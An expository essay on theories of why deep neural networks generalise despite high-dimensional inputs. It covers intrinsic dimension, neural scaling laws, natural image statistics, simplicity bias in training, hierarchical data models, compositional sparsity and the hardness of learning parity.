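A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If a learner can assume only that similar images have similar labels, it needs a training example near every image it might have to classify. Ten points spaced 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1. Covering a square at the same spacing takes 100 points, and covering a d-dimensional cube takes 10^d. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 2^d, and for CIFAR-10, 2^d has 925 digits. Statisticians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

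The classical explanation is that the function being learned is smooth. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, gives the standard rates. If the outputs for two inputs can differ at most in proportion to the distance between them, the error falls no faster than about P^(−1/d), where P is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the inputs. If the function has m derivatives, the error falls as P^(−m/d). To get an exponent of 1/2 on CIFAR-10, a function would need 1,536 derivatives, which Favero considers implausible. Smoothness helps much more if the data have fewer dimensions than they seem to.

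### The manifold hypothesis

When a fixed camera photographs a cup on a turntable, only the angle of the cup changes between photographs. Each photograph has thousands of pixel values, but the photographs all lie along a closed curve in pixel space. If the brightness of the lighting also varies, they lie on a two-dimensional surface. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data also lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The number of dimensions of this manifold is called the intrinsic dimension of the data.

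Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Around a point on a curve, doubling the radius takes in twice as many neighbours. On a surface it takes in four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many, so the rate at which neighbours accumulate gives an estimate of d. With between 3 and 20 neighbours, the estimates were:

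| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 to 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 to 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

The true dimensions may be higher than estimated. Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial dog photographs made by an image generator with 128 input numbers. The images cannot have more dimensions than the number of inputs varied. With 10,000 images, the estimate rose as the team varied more inputs, up to 32. When they varied 64 or 128 inputs, it levelled off between 20 and about 32, so images with an estimate in that range could have a much higher dimension. Other methods gave 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10, although they had also done badly on the artificial dogs.

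There is good evidence that a low dimension makes learning easier. Pope and colleagues trained a residual network to tell basenjis from beagles in images made by a generator. When more of the generator's inputs varied, the network needed more training images to reach a given test error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels across, with the number of varying inputs fixed, made almost no difference. Dimension matched difficulty less closely on real images. SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer in difficulty than their estimated dimensions would suggest, and Pope and colleagues concluded that other features of the data matter too.

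One of these must be the relation between images and labels. Shuffling the labels does not change the intrinsic dimension of the images, so low dimension alone cannot explain why a model generalises with real labels but not with shuffled ones. It helps only if the labels vary gradually along the surface on which the images lie, so that nearby images usually share a label.

### From dimension to scaling exponent

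In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) used the manifold hypothesis to derive a numerical prediction about the scaling law for model size. Under this law, when data are plentiful, the loss above its floor falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters.

Suppose a network approximates a smooth function on a d-dimensional manifold by dividing the manifold into small cubes with sides of length s and fitting a linear function in each. Covering a region of fixed size takes about s^(−d) cubes. If each cube uses a fixed number of parameters, the total number of parameters N is proportional to s^(−d), so s is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of the linear fit in each cube is proportional to s², so the squared-error loss is proportional to s⁴, and therefore to N^(−4/d).

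This argument suits networks of rectified linear units because they compute piecewise linear functions. The usual classification loss gives the same exponent because it also grows with the square of the error near its minimum.

If α is 4/d, halving the loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters. With d = 20, that is 2⁵, or 32 times as many. If d were 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the factor would have 232 digits, and enlarging a network to any size that anyone could build would barely reduce the loss.

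Sharma and Kaplan tested the relation on artificial tasks in which networks learned to imitate a random network with 2 to 19 inputs. The measured dimension was close to 4/α throughout. It was also close for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, though the power laws for MNIST and SVHN were less clear.

Sharma and Kaplan also predicted an exception for targets that are sums of functions with separate inputs. A network can learn such functions separately, so the hardest one determines how fast the loss falls. When the target was the sum of three functions, each with three inputs of its own, the data had about nine dimensions, but the loss fell as fast as it would with about three. They therefore treat 4/d as a lower limit on α, which a target with simple structure can exceed.

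Language models seem to exceed it by a wide margin. Their measured exponent of about 0.076 would correspond to 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. With d = 90, the formula implies that halving the loss could take up to 6 million times as many parameters, while the measured exponent implies about 9,000 times as many. The dimension also depended on which texts they compared. It was 90 or more across different passages, but about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens. They concluded that one number may not describe text well.

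The theory also fails the test of independence, because Sharma and Kaplan measured d in the final layer of trained networks. They expect it to depend on the task and perhaps on the architecture. Other researchers had found a lower dimension (about 8) and a higher exponent (about 0.5 for the error rate) in stronger networks trained on CIFAR-10. These figures fit 4/d, but the photographs were the same, so at least part of the change in d came from the learner. If d were measured from the pixels instead, the prediction would depend on the method used to estimate it. With the estimates of 7 and 96 for CIFAR-10, halving the loss would take about 3 times or about 17 million times as many parameters.

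### The comparison with kernel methods

Even 26 dimensions are a lot for a learner that relies only on nearby inputs having similar outputs. If its error falls as P^(−1/d), where P is the number of training examples and d is the dimension, halving the error would take about 67 million times as many examples.

Favero raises a more serious objection, based on kernel methods. A kernel method predicts the output for a new image by combining contributions from the training images, usually giving more weight to those that are more similar. The measure of similarity is fixed in advance, so the method learns no features. Kernel methods can still exploit both smoothness and low intrinsic dimension. If data lie on a low-dimensional surface, for example, a new image has closer neighbours in the training set, which helps an unmodified kernel method. Yet deep networks often do far better on the same data,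 so these two properties cannot explain their advantage over kernel methods.

Symmetry in the data reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but usually not by enough. A shifted picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, and building this symmetry into a learner can cut the number of examples it needs by a factor of up to the number of possible shifts. For a 32 by 32 image, that factor is at most 1,024, which is useful but small compared with the curse of dimensionality.

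Locality has a larger effect on how quickly error falls as training data grows. Favero analysed kernel versions of convolutional networks with one hidden layer, on targets that were sums of functions of small patches. If the filters were at least as large as the patches, the exponent of the learning curve depended on filter size, not image size. With a filter covering nine values, the problem is roughly nine-dimensional, however large the image is. These targets were artificial, and whether the result helps to explain success on photographs depends on how the pixels of real photographs are related.

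### Scaling in natural images

Batterman and Woodward base their explanation on these relations. They say that photographs consist of regions where brightness changes gradually, separated by abrupt edges, and that this mixture looks much the same at every scale.

The evidence for similarity across scales began with Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, who analysed 70 photographs of woodland in New Jersey. One can describe any image as a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine. The spatial frequency k is the number of stripes per degree of the visual field, and the power spectrum S(k) gives the strength of the contrast at each frequency. Ruderman and Bialek found that

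S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19 ± 0.01

where A is a constant. The law held over a range in which the highest frequency was about 300 times the lowest. Each doubling of the frequency cut the power by a factor of about 3.5, whether the stripes were broad or fine. An image of unrelated pixels would have equal power at all frequencies.

They also averaged the contrast over blocks of up to 32 by 32 pixels. If the 1,024 pixels in the largest blocks were independent, their average would nearly always follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The distribution of block averages kept the same shape at every block size, with far more extreme values than a Gaussian has, so pixels must be related over long distances.

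Batterman and Woodward describe a later experiment in which Ruderman turned each pixel black if its contrast was below average and white if it was above. This removed all the shades of grey, but η changed only from 0.19 to 0.20, so the scaling must come mostly from the layout of light and dark areas.

Ruderman reproduced it with a simple model. Imagine cutting shapes of many sizes out of thin card, painting each a random shade of grey and dropping them on the ground until they cover it. Two points on the same visible piece have the same shade, and two points on different pieces have unrelated shades. The correlation between points at distance x is therefore proportional to the probability that they lie on the same piece:

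P_same(x) = p₂(x) / (p₁(x) + p₂(x))

Here p₂ is the probability that a randomly dropped piece covers both points, and p₁ is the probability that it covers exactly one. The formula holds because the points match exactly when the topmost piece that covers at least one of them covers both. When the apparent sizes of the pieces follow a power law, so does P_same, and therefore so does the correlation between pixels.

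Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz (2001) disputed this explanation in *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images*, arguing that the edges where objects overlap are enough to produce approximate scaling for a wide variety of object sizes. They gave slopes for natural images of between −1.5 and −3, with a mean near −2, while Ruderman and Bialek found a slope of −1.81 for their images of woods. Nevado, Turiel and Parga (2001), in *Scene dependence of the non-gaussian scaling properties of natural images*, found that most images had the same type of statistics but that the exponents varied with the scene. Batterman and Woodward call the scaling universal, which is fair for its general form but too strong for the slopes and exponents.

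Batterman and Woodward also rely on work by Noam Levi and Yaron Oz, who found similar power laws in the covariances of several image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Covariance measures how two pixels vary together. Levi and Oz got the same power law from artificial Gaussian data with suitable correlations. A Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its means and covariances, so the power law cannot be evidence of the more complex structure that Batterman and Woodward infer from it. Ruderman and Bialek's block averages are better evidence of such structure, because the averages did not follow a Gaussian distribution.

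### Two-point and higher correlations

The more complex structure Batterman and Woodward refer to consists of higher-order correlations. A one-point statistic is the average value of a pixel, a two-point correlation is the average product of two pixels' values, and a three-point correlation is the average product of three. If white pixels are set to 1 and black pixels to 0, these are the probabilities that one, two or three chosen pixels are all white.

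Two classes can have the same means and two-point correlations but different three-point correlations. Suppose images have three pixels. In class A the number of white pixels is always odd, in class B it is always even, and all the allowed patterns are equally common. In both classes, each pixel is white half the time and each pair is white a quarter of the time. But all three pixels are white a quarter of the time in class A and never in class B. A classifier that used only means and two-point correlations would do no better than chance.

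Batterman and Woodward borrow the idea from the physics of materials. A block made of equal layers of a good and a poor conductor of heat, with diffusivities of 9 and 1, has an effective diffusivity of 5 along the layers and 1.8 across them. The proportions are the same in both directions, so the difference comes from the arrangement of the layers, which physicists describe with correlations among many points. By analogy, Batterman and Woodward suggest that two-point correlations help to show which pixels belong to the same object, and that telling a dog from a cat requires higher-order correlations.

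With the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, they tested this on MNIST. They converted the digits to black and white and calculated, for each digit, how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart were both white. They then added a third pixel at a fixed offset. The three-point plots differed more clearly between digits, for instance between sevens and fours, than the two-point plots. However, they judged this by eye and did not measure how many digits a classifier could identify from either set of statistics.

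MNIST is also weak evidence that higher-order correlations matter. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated artificial images using only the means and covariances of each class and the permitted range of pixel values. The generated digits were clearly recognisable. Batterman and Woodward's two-point statistics looked less informative partly because they averaged over all positions in the image, which discards the strokes' locations. CIFAR-10 supports Batterman and Woodward's view better, since images generated in the same way looked nothing like aeroplanes, cats or trucks.

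The proposal becomes harder to test as the order rises. A CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of pixel values and 4.8 billion triples, so 50,000 training images cannot determine the correlation of every triple separately. Because pixel values are bounded, the correlations of all orders together determine the distribution exactly. Without a limit on the order, the claim that a network uses correlations therefore means little more than that it learns something about the distribution. To pass the test of prediction, a theory would have to specify which correlations matter and how many examples a network needs to learn them.

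### Which statistics networks learn first

A more testable claim is that networks first learn to classify by simple statistics, such as means and covariances, and later learn to use higher-order ones. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed this in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* and call it the distributional simplicity bias.

Refinetti and colleagues analysed mathematically how a single unit learns to separate points from two rectangles. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped function. They expanded the average gradient in powers of the weights. The lowest term depends only on the difference between the class means, so the boundary first forms between the two centres. The next term includes the covariances and turns the boundary towards Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical solution.

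For example, suppose the centres of two classes are 1 unit apart both horizontally and vertically, but the points in each class have a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. A classifier based on the means alone gives both directions equal weight. Fisher's discriminant gives the horizontal direction a ninth of the weight of the vertical, because a horizontal difference is much weaker evidence of the class.

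In Refinetti and colleagues' example, the third-order statistics added nothing, and the fourth-order ones moved the boundary closer to the best possible one. The boundary remained a straight line, so the unit improved by using more information about the data without changing the type of function. In this small case, the theory passes the test of mechanism because it connects particular statistics to particular changes in the weights.

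For real networks, Refinetti and colleagues used three imitations, or clones, of the CIFAR-10 training set. The most realistic one, from a diffusion model, was the work of Nakkiran and colleagues. They trained copies of one residual network on the real images and on each clone, from the same starting weights, and tested them all on real images:

| Training set | What it preserves | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
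|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clone | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Clone from a simpler image generator | Some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Clone from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, then, the network could have learned just as much from blurry Gaussian patterns as it did from real photographs. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order of learning in other convolutional networks and in transformers for images, including networks already trained on ImageNet.

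Two networks can be equally accurate but classify images differently, so Belrose and colleagues reversed the design, training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test they adjusted each pixel's values to match the distribution of another class. A dog given the colours of the goldfish class still looks like a dog, but between about 16 and 4,000 steps into training, networks tended to assign such images to the class whose distribution the images matched. The effect was strongest at around 500 steps.

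In another test, Belrose and colleagues used artificial images that matched the mean and covariance of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. The networks' loss on these images first fell and then rose as training continued. The rise indicates that the networks had begun to depend on structure that the artificial images lacked.

These statistics also distinguish data with real labels from data with random labels. When labels are random, all the classes have the same means, covariances and higher-order correlations, apart from chance differences in sampling, so a network can find no difference between them that carries over to new images. But the order in which a network learns these statistics still doesn't give a value for its final test error.

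### From small images to language models

Most of this evidence comes from small images, which isn't enough for the test of reach. Belrose and colleagues extended the idea to text by proving that the frequencies of n-grams, or sequences of n tokens, are the counterpart of correlations between pixels. Suppose one number is 1 when the first token is "the" and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the second token is "cat" and 0 otherwise. The average of their product is the frequency of "the cat". The frequencies of two-token sequences, or bigrams, thus correspond to two-point correlations, and those of three-token sequences to three-point correlations.

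They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on artificial text in which the only regularities were the frequencies of single tokens or of bigrams. As with the image classifiers, the loss fell early in training and then rose. It later fell again, to a lower level than before, because the models had acquired in-context learning and could work out the text's statistics as they read it. Simple statistics therefore describe an early stage of a language model's training quite well, but not the abilities that come later.

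*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites two findings about how language models develop during training. Chang and Bergen (2025) found that the models develop a small subnetwork for bigrams early in training. Michaelov and colleagues found that the models' predictions follow the frequencies of single tokens very early on.

The same paper raises the doubt that networks might learn common patterns first, and that common patterns might happen to be simple. The two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary text, because a phrase such as "the cat sat" can never be more frequent than a shorter phrase it contains, such as "the cat". A long licence notice repeated on thousands of web pages would be a better test. A model that learns simpler patterns first should learn a rare pair of words before the long-range regularities of the notice, whereas a model that learns common patterns first should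 learn the notice before the rare pair.

Controlled experiments that change the training text could settle this, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that few teams run them at realistic scale because of the cost. It also describes evidence that the frequencies of people, places and other entities in the training data affect how models learn facts about them. This evidence fits the explanation by frequency at least as well.

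Longer n-grams alone cannot explain what large models do later in training. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams and 125 trillion three-token sequences, several times the number of tokens in a 15-trillion-token training set. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but many sensible sequences of ten or twenty tokens will also be missing from any training text. A table of n-gram frequencies gives no guidance about a sentence that contains one of these missing sequences. A model has to relate the new sequence to others that did occur, and higher-order correlations do not specify how.

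## Hierarchical and compositional structure in the data

A sentence that appears in no training text is usually still made of familiar phrases, which are made of familiar words. Photographs have a similar structure, since a face contains eyes and an eye contains edges and curves. Theorists describe data built from parts within parts as hierarchical or compositional. If real data are like this, a network could handle a new example by recognising the parts and how they fit together.

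### The argument from physical processes

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argued that physical processes tend to produce learnable data. They noted that a greyscale photograph with a million pixels and 256 possible shades per pixel can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for the probability that a photograph shows a cat would need a separate number for each form, far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Networks with only millions of parameters classify photographs well, so the rules that matter in practice must be a tiny and unusual subset of all rules.

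Physics gives some reasons to expect simple rules. Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 moments, and the logarithm of a recording's probability involves products of at most two pressures. Specifying the probabilities then takes 501,501 numbers. If only neighbouring moments affect each other directly, it takes about 2,000, and if the same rule also applies at every moment, it takes 3.

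Physical processes also tend to work in stages. In a simplified example, Lin and colleagues start with a single bit that chooses between a cat and a dog. The choice of animal sets the probabilities of its colour, shape and posture. The next steps turn the animal into a flat image, move and resize it, and add a background. Each step needs only a modest number of parameters, so the whole process does too. Lin and colleagues proved that a classifier can reverse such a process one step at a time and lose no information about the animal beyond what the process itself destroyed. The theorem does not guarantee that the reverse steps are easy to compute.

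A network with many layers can follow such a sequence with far fewer units than a shallow one. Lin and colleagues proved that multiplying n numbers in a single hidden layer takes at least 2^n units, which is 65,536 for 16 numbers. A deep network can multiply the 16 numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 15 multiplications with four units each, or 60 units.

The argument is less convincing for text, which no simple physical law generates. Lin and colleagues say only that they expect text, drawings and music to resemble natural data more than they resemble random functions. Their argument also covers only what networks can represent and how large they must be. Batterman and Woodward object that the more interesting problem is how networks find the functions that work.

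### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied that problem with artificial data called the random hierarchy model. Each input starts as a class label at the top of a tree. A production rule replaces the label with s symbols. Further rules replace each of those with s symbols from the next level down, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the bottom row, which has d = s^L symbols, and has to name the class.

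Each symbol has m rules, which the researchers draw at random when they create the task and then keep fixed. The m groups that can replace the same symbol are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the class. No group can come from two different symbols. In a small example with two classes, two levels, groups of two, and three symbols per level, the rules might be:

| Symbol | Groups that can replace it |
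|---|---|
| Class 1 | pp, pq, qr |
| Class 2 | pr, qp, rq |
| p | aa, bc, cb |
| q | ab, ca, bb |
| r | ac, ba, cc |

Class 1 might become pq, then p might become bc and q might become ab, giving the input bcab. Each class has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible inputs. In general, with n_c classes, the number of possible inputs is n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)), which grows exponentially with the input length d.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one more layer than the tree had levels. They defined the sample complexity, P*, as the smallest training set that brought the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. In their experiments it closely followed

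P* ≈ n_c · m^L

With groups of two, and with eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, the formulas give:

| Levels | Symbols per input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 |

In Cagnetta and colleagues' tests on trees with two levels, networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. If this holds for taller trees, going from three levels to four multiplies the shallow network's requirement by about 17 million and the deep network's by 8. The deep network's requirement grows as a power of the input length (here, the cube), so it avoids the curse of dimensionality.

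Neither smoothness nor a low-dimensional manifold can explain this success, because in the table's example every possible sequence of symbols occurs and changing one symbol can change the class. Deep networks also failed when the team trained them in the neural tangent kernel regime, where features hardly change, even when their architecture matched the tree. Unlike smoothness, the random hierarchy model therefore offers a reason why networks that learn features should outperform kernel methods.

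### How a network can discover synonyms

The intermediate symbols p, q and r are not in the network's input, but the network can detect them through their correlation with the class. In the small example, two of the three rules for class 1 begin with p, as does one of the three for class 2. If the classes are equally common, two thirds of the inputs that begin with aa, bc or cb belong to class 1. The share is half for inputs that begin with ab, ca or bb, and zero for those that begin with ac, ba or cc. A learner that counts these frequencies can sort the nine pairs into three sets of synonyms. It can then replace each pair with one symbol, which shortens the input from four symbols to two, and repeat the process.

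Learning requires enough examples for these differences to stand out from chance variation. With v symbols per level, there are mv possible groups at the bottom of the tree. A class can lead to a given position through m^L sequences of rules, of which about m^L/(mv) produce each group. The random choice of rules makes this number vary between groups by a fraction of about 1/√(m^L/(mv)), which is the signal. In a sample of P examples, about P/(n_c·m·v) belong to a given class and have a given group in a given position. Chance changes this count by a fraction of about 1/√(P/(n_c·m·v)), which is the noise. The signal equals the noise when P = n_c · m^L, the sample complexity that the team had measured.

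Cagnetta and colleagues connected this to training by analysing a simplified network that sees only one group of symbols. One step of gradient descent changes each hidden unit's response to a group according to how often that group occurs with each class. Two synonyms occur equally often with any given class, so with enough data the unit responds to both in the same way. They also swapped synonyms in the inputs of full networks and measured how much the internal activity changed. The second layer stopped reacting to swaps at the lowest level once the training set reached about P*, and later layers stopped reacting to swaps higher in the tree.

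In this artificial setting, the theory passes the tests of prediction and mechanism. Later work has strengthened it. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn usable substitutes for the rules, layer by layer, from inputs and class labels alone. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) relates the difficulty of learning to the distance in the tree between a group of symbols and what the network has to predict. A class label is at the top of the tree, so the lowest rules are the hardest to learn from it.

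### Tests on real images and text

Cagnetta and colleagues used their formula to estimate that CIFAR-10, with ten classes, requires between 1,250 and 33,750 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. The estimate assumes three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. The team chose these numbers of levels and synonyms because they seemed reasonable, and did not measure them in photographs. With four levels, the upper estimate would be about half a million. The theory can therefore be made to fit CIFAR-10, but it has not successfully predicted how many images networks need.

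Favero describes a better test using diffusion models. The experimenter adds noise to a picture and has the model remove it. The model returns nearly the same picture after a little noise, but a different one after a lot. For hierarchical data, the theory predicts that the class of the object will stay the same up to a threshold of noise and then change abruptly, while small details change gradually. Experiments on photographs found this pattern. Just beyond the threshold, the new picture could show a different kind of object but keep some of the original's details.

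Favero also examined which parts of an image or text change together when a model adds and removes noise. The changes came in blocks, which were largest near the threshold, as the theory predicts. Diffusion models trained for longer or on more data produced texts and images that were coherent over longer distances, as expected if a model learns to combine small parts before large ones.

These results support the idea that images and text are hierarchical, though other kinds of structure might produce similar patterns. The experiments rely on trained networks to reveal the hierarchy, so they fail the test of independence. They also do not measure the number of levels or synonyms in a photograph, which the sample complexity formula requires.

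Other evidence comes from inside trained networks. *Deep learning as program synthesis* recounts how Olah and colleagues traced the connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A unit that responds to dog heads receives strong input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. This shows that a successful network can build large features from small ones. The finding is weaker evidence that the photographs themselves have a hierarchy, because a convolutional network combines nearby features by design.

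Real language is also less regular than the random hierarchy model, in which every tree has the same shape and every sentence the same length. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) relaxes this by letting a symbol produce either two or three others. With L levels, sentences then have between 2^L and 3^L symbols, and the boundaries between their parts are no longer in fixed positions. Networks still learned to work out the structure. But all the branches still have the same depth and the rules are still random, unlike in English.

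### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues have proposed a much more general version of the idea, without fixed trees or random rules. Poggio and Fraser (2024) argued in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* that successful learning depends on the target being a combination of simple functions. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), including Poggio, developed the argument in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*.

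A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if one can build it from smaller functions whose number grows no faster than some power of d, and whose maximum number of inputs stays fixed as d grows. For example, the function that picks the largest of eight numbers depends on all eight, but one can compute it with seven comparisons of two numbers.

Deep networks can represent such functions with relatively few parameters. Danhofer and colleagues state that a shallow network may need about ε^(−d) parameters to approximate a function of d variables with error ε, while a deep network whose connections mirror the function's structure needs about d·ε^(−2). For ten variables and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the shallow network may need ten billion parameters and the deep network a thousand.

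Danhofer and colleagues also proved that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. A calculation is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The proof translates the calculation into a circuit of logic gates, each with only a few inputs. The number of gates also grows no faster than a power of the input's length. If labelling photographs and continuing a text can be done efficiently, as seems likely, they are compositionally sparse too.

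This generality is also the thesis's main weakness, because efficiently computable functions include many that networks cannot learn. A property that all efficiently computable functions share cannot explain why networks learn some and not others. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, writing that "any explanation which works for arbitrary targets is insufficient".

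Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity does not guarantee efficient learning. They cite 1986 work by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali on functions that a short program can compute but that look random to any efficient observer without the program's secret key. Such functions exist if some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse, as modern cryptography assumes. If someone used such a function to label the photographs in CIFAR-10, the labels would be compositionally sparse. A network trained on them would still do no better on new photographs than one trained on random labels, so compositional sparsity fails the test of discrimination.

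A target can be both local and compositional and still take exponentially many examples to learn. Favero found this for labels generated by very wide, deep convolutional networks with random weights, which build their labels hierarchically from small patches.

### Parity

Parity is the standard example of a simple function that networks fail to learn. The input is a string of d bits, of which k are relevant, and the learner isn't told which. The label indicates whether an odd number of the relevant bits are 1. The earlier example of images with an odd or even number of white pixels was a parity problem with three relevant bits.

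Parity is compositionally sparse because it can be computed with XOR gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Finding the parity of eight bits takes seven gates, with four applied to pairs of bits, two to pairs of the results, and one to the last two results. A network with one hidden layer and k + 1 units can also compute the parity of k bits exactly (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025, *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*). If those k bits are hidden among d input bits, about d examples are enough to identify them, because each example gives an equation about which bits are relevant and Gaussian elimination can solve the equations.

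Gradient descent nevertheless fails when k, the number of relevant bits, is large. The gradient for a hidden unit is an average over examples that depends on how the unit's activity correlates with the label. Flipping one relevant bit always reverses the label but usually leaves the unit's activity almost unchanged, so the two inputs' contributions to the average nearly cancel. With many relevant bits, the average is close to zero. Shoshani and Shamir proved that, for a unit with random weights that switches on when its total input is positive, the average square of its correlation with the parity is below 6·e^(−k/4). For 100 relevant bits, this bound is less than one in ten billion.

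They then proved that gradient descent with small random perturbations needs a number of steps exponential in k to make meaningful progress. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and standard random starting weights. Earlier theorems had shown that any algorithm of this type must fail on some parity, but this one applies to every parity with enough relevant bits. One can avoid this limit by designing a network whose training carries out the elimination method.

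Parities with few relevant bits are learnable, but the number of examples needed rises quickly with each additional relevant bit. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives a lower limit of about d^(k−1) examples, for k relevant bits out of d, for methods such as gradient descent that work from averages over the data. With 100 input bits, that is about 10,000 examples for three relevant bits and 10¹⁸ for ten. The elimination method needs about a hundred in both cases.

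In tree tensor networks, simplified models that can represent any tree of logic gates in which each input appears once, parity is hard to learn because the loss is extremely flat around a half-learned solution. With n bits, changing the weights by a small amount δ lowers the loss by at most roughly δ^(n/2), which for 40 bits and a change of 0.1 is 10⁻²⁰, up to a constant. Furman and colleagues proved that, for every target these networks can represent, a local minimum (a setting of the weights that any small change would make worse) with the smallest possible weights is also the best solution overall. Parity is one of these targets, so bad minima of this kind cannot be what separates it from learnable functions.

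Parity also shows that the hierarchy in the random hierarchy model helps deep networks generalise only when groups of symbols are correlated with the class. Cagnetta and colleagues created a version with the same kind of tree but chose the rules so that no group of symbols was more common in one class than another. With two classes, two symbols and two rules per symbol, this version is the parity problem, as *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also notes. Deep convolutional networks matched to the tree stayed close to chance, especially with more than two symbols, even after training on over 90% of all possible inputs.

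### Conditions that would exclude parity

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *The Implications of Local Correlation on Learning Some Deep Functions*, proposed such correlations as the missing condition. They required both small parts of the input and the results of intermediate steps in the target function to be correlated with the label. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) had similarly suggested that combinations of local features explain image labels well but do not explain parities of many bits.

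Malach and Shalev-Shwartz demonstrated the difference with a parity of 5 relevant bits out of 128. When each bit was equally likely to take either value, a network with one hidden layer failed completely. When one value had a probability of 0.6, the same network learned the function perfectly. By their formula, each relevant bit then agrees with the label 50.08% of the time, compared with 50.02% for always giving the more common label. Only the input distribution changed, so this weak correlation, or another statistical effect of the change, decided whether training succeeded.

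They also proved that gradient descent, applied one layer at a time, can learn any tree of two-input logic gates if every gate that matters is sufficiently correlated with the label. Without that correlation, the method fails. The proof assumes that the network's connections match the tree, so the result depends on the architecture as well. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of this work, showed that some of these learnable trees would need exponentially many units in a shallow network with bounded weights.

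Part of this condition is easy to measure in photographs. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a linear classifier to name the class of an image from a single patch of 3 by 3 pixels:

| Dataset | Accuracy from one patch | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | 18.0% to 21.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 0.25% to 0.46% | 0.1% |

The lower and higher figures come from patches in different parts of the image. This measurement passes the independence test because it requires no deep network. It also passes the discrimination test, because the correlation would vanish with random labels or a uniform parity.

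Intermediate steps are harder to check because nobody knows what they are in a photograph. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz used the layers of a trained ResNet-50 as a substitute and found that activity at single positions predicted the class better than chance, even in early layers. But that network had already learned the task, so the result is not independent evidence that the task was learnable. A patch might also predict the class without being useful for the next step. Blue pixels, for example, make a ship or an aeroplane more likely but may not help a network recognise a wing.

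Another proposal is that natural targets resemble staircase functions, in which each complicated term extends a simpler one. If bits take the values +1 and −1, an example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, whose last term is the parity of the three bits. Because x₁ alone correlates with the target, gradient descent can find it first, then add x₂ and then x₃. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents these functions as a candidate for what deep networks can learn efficiently. Danhofer and colleagues cite a proof that specialised networks trained layer by layer can learn them efficiently. They suggest that real problems may have this staircase structure, but leave open which compositional functions networks can learn in general.

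The data can also include the intermediate results. If each training example for parity lists the running parity after every relevant bit, each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next relevant bit. Revealing even one of three relevant bits reduces the lower limit for parities from about d² examples to about d, or from a million to a thousand when d is 1,000.

Danhofer and colleagues apply this to language models. They show that a network can learn any efficiently computable function if it has training sets for each of the simple functions that make up the larger one. Text often contains these simple steps, as when a textbook works through a calculation line by line. They suggest this may explain some of language models' complex reasoning, and why models solve harder problems when they write out their steps.

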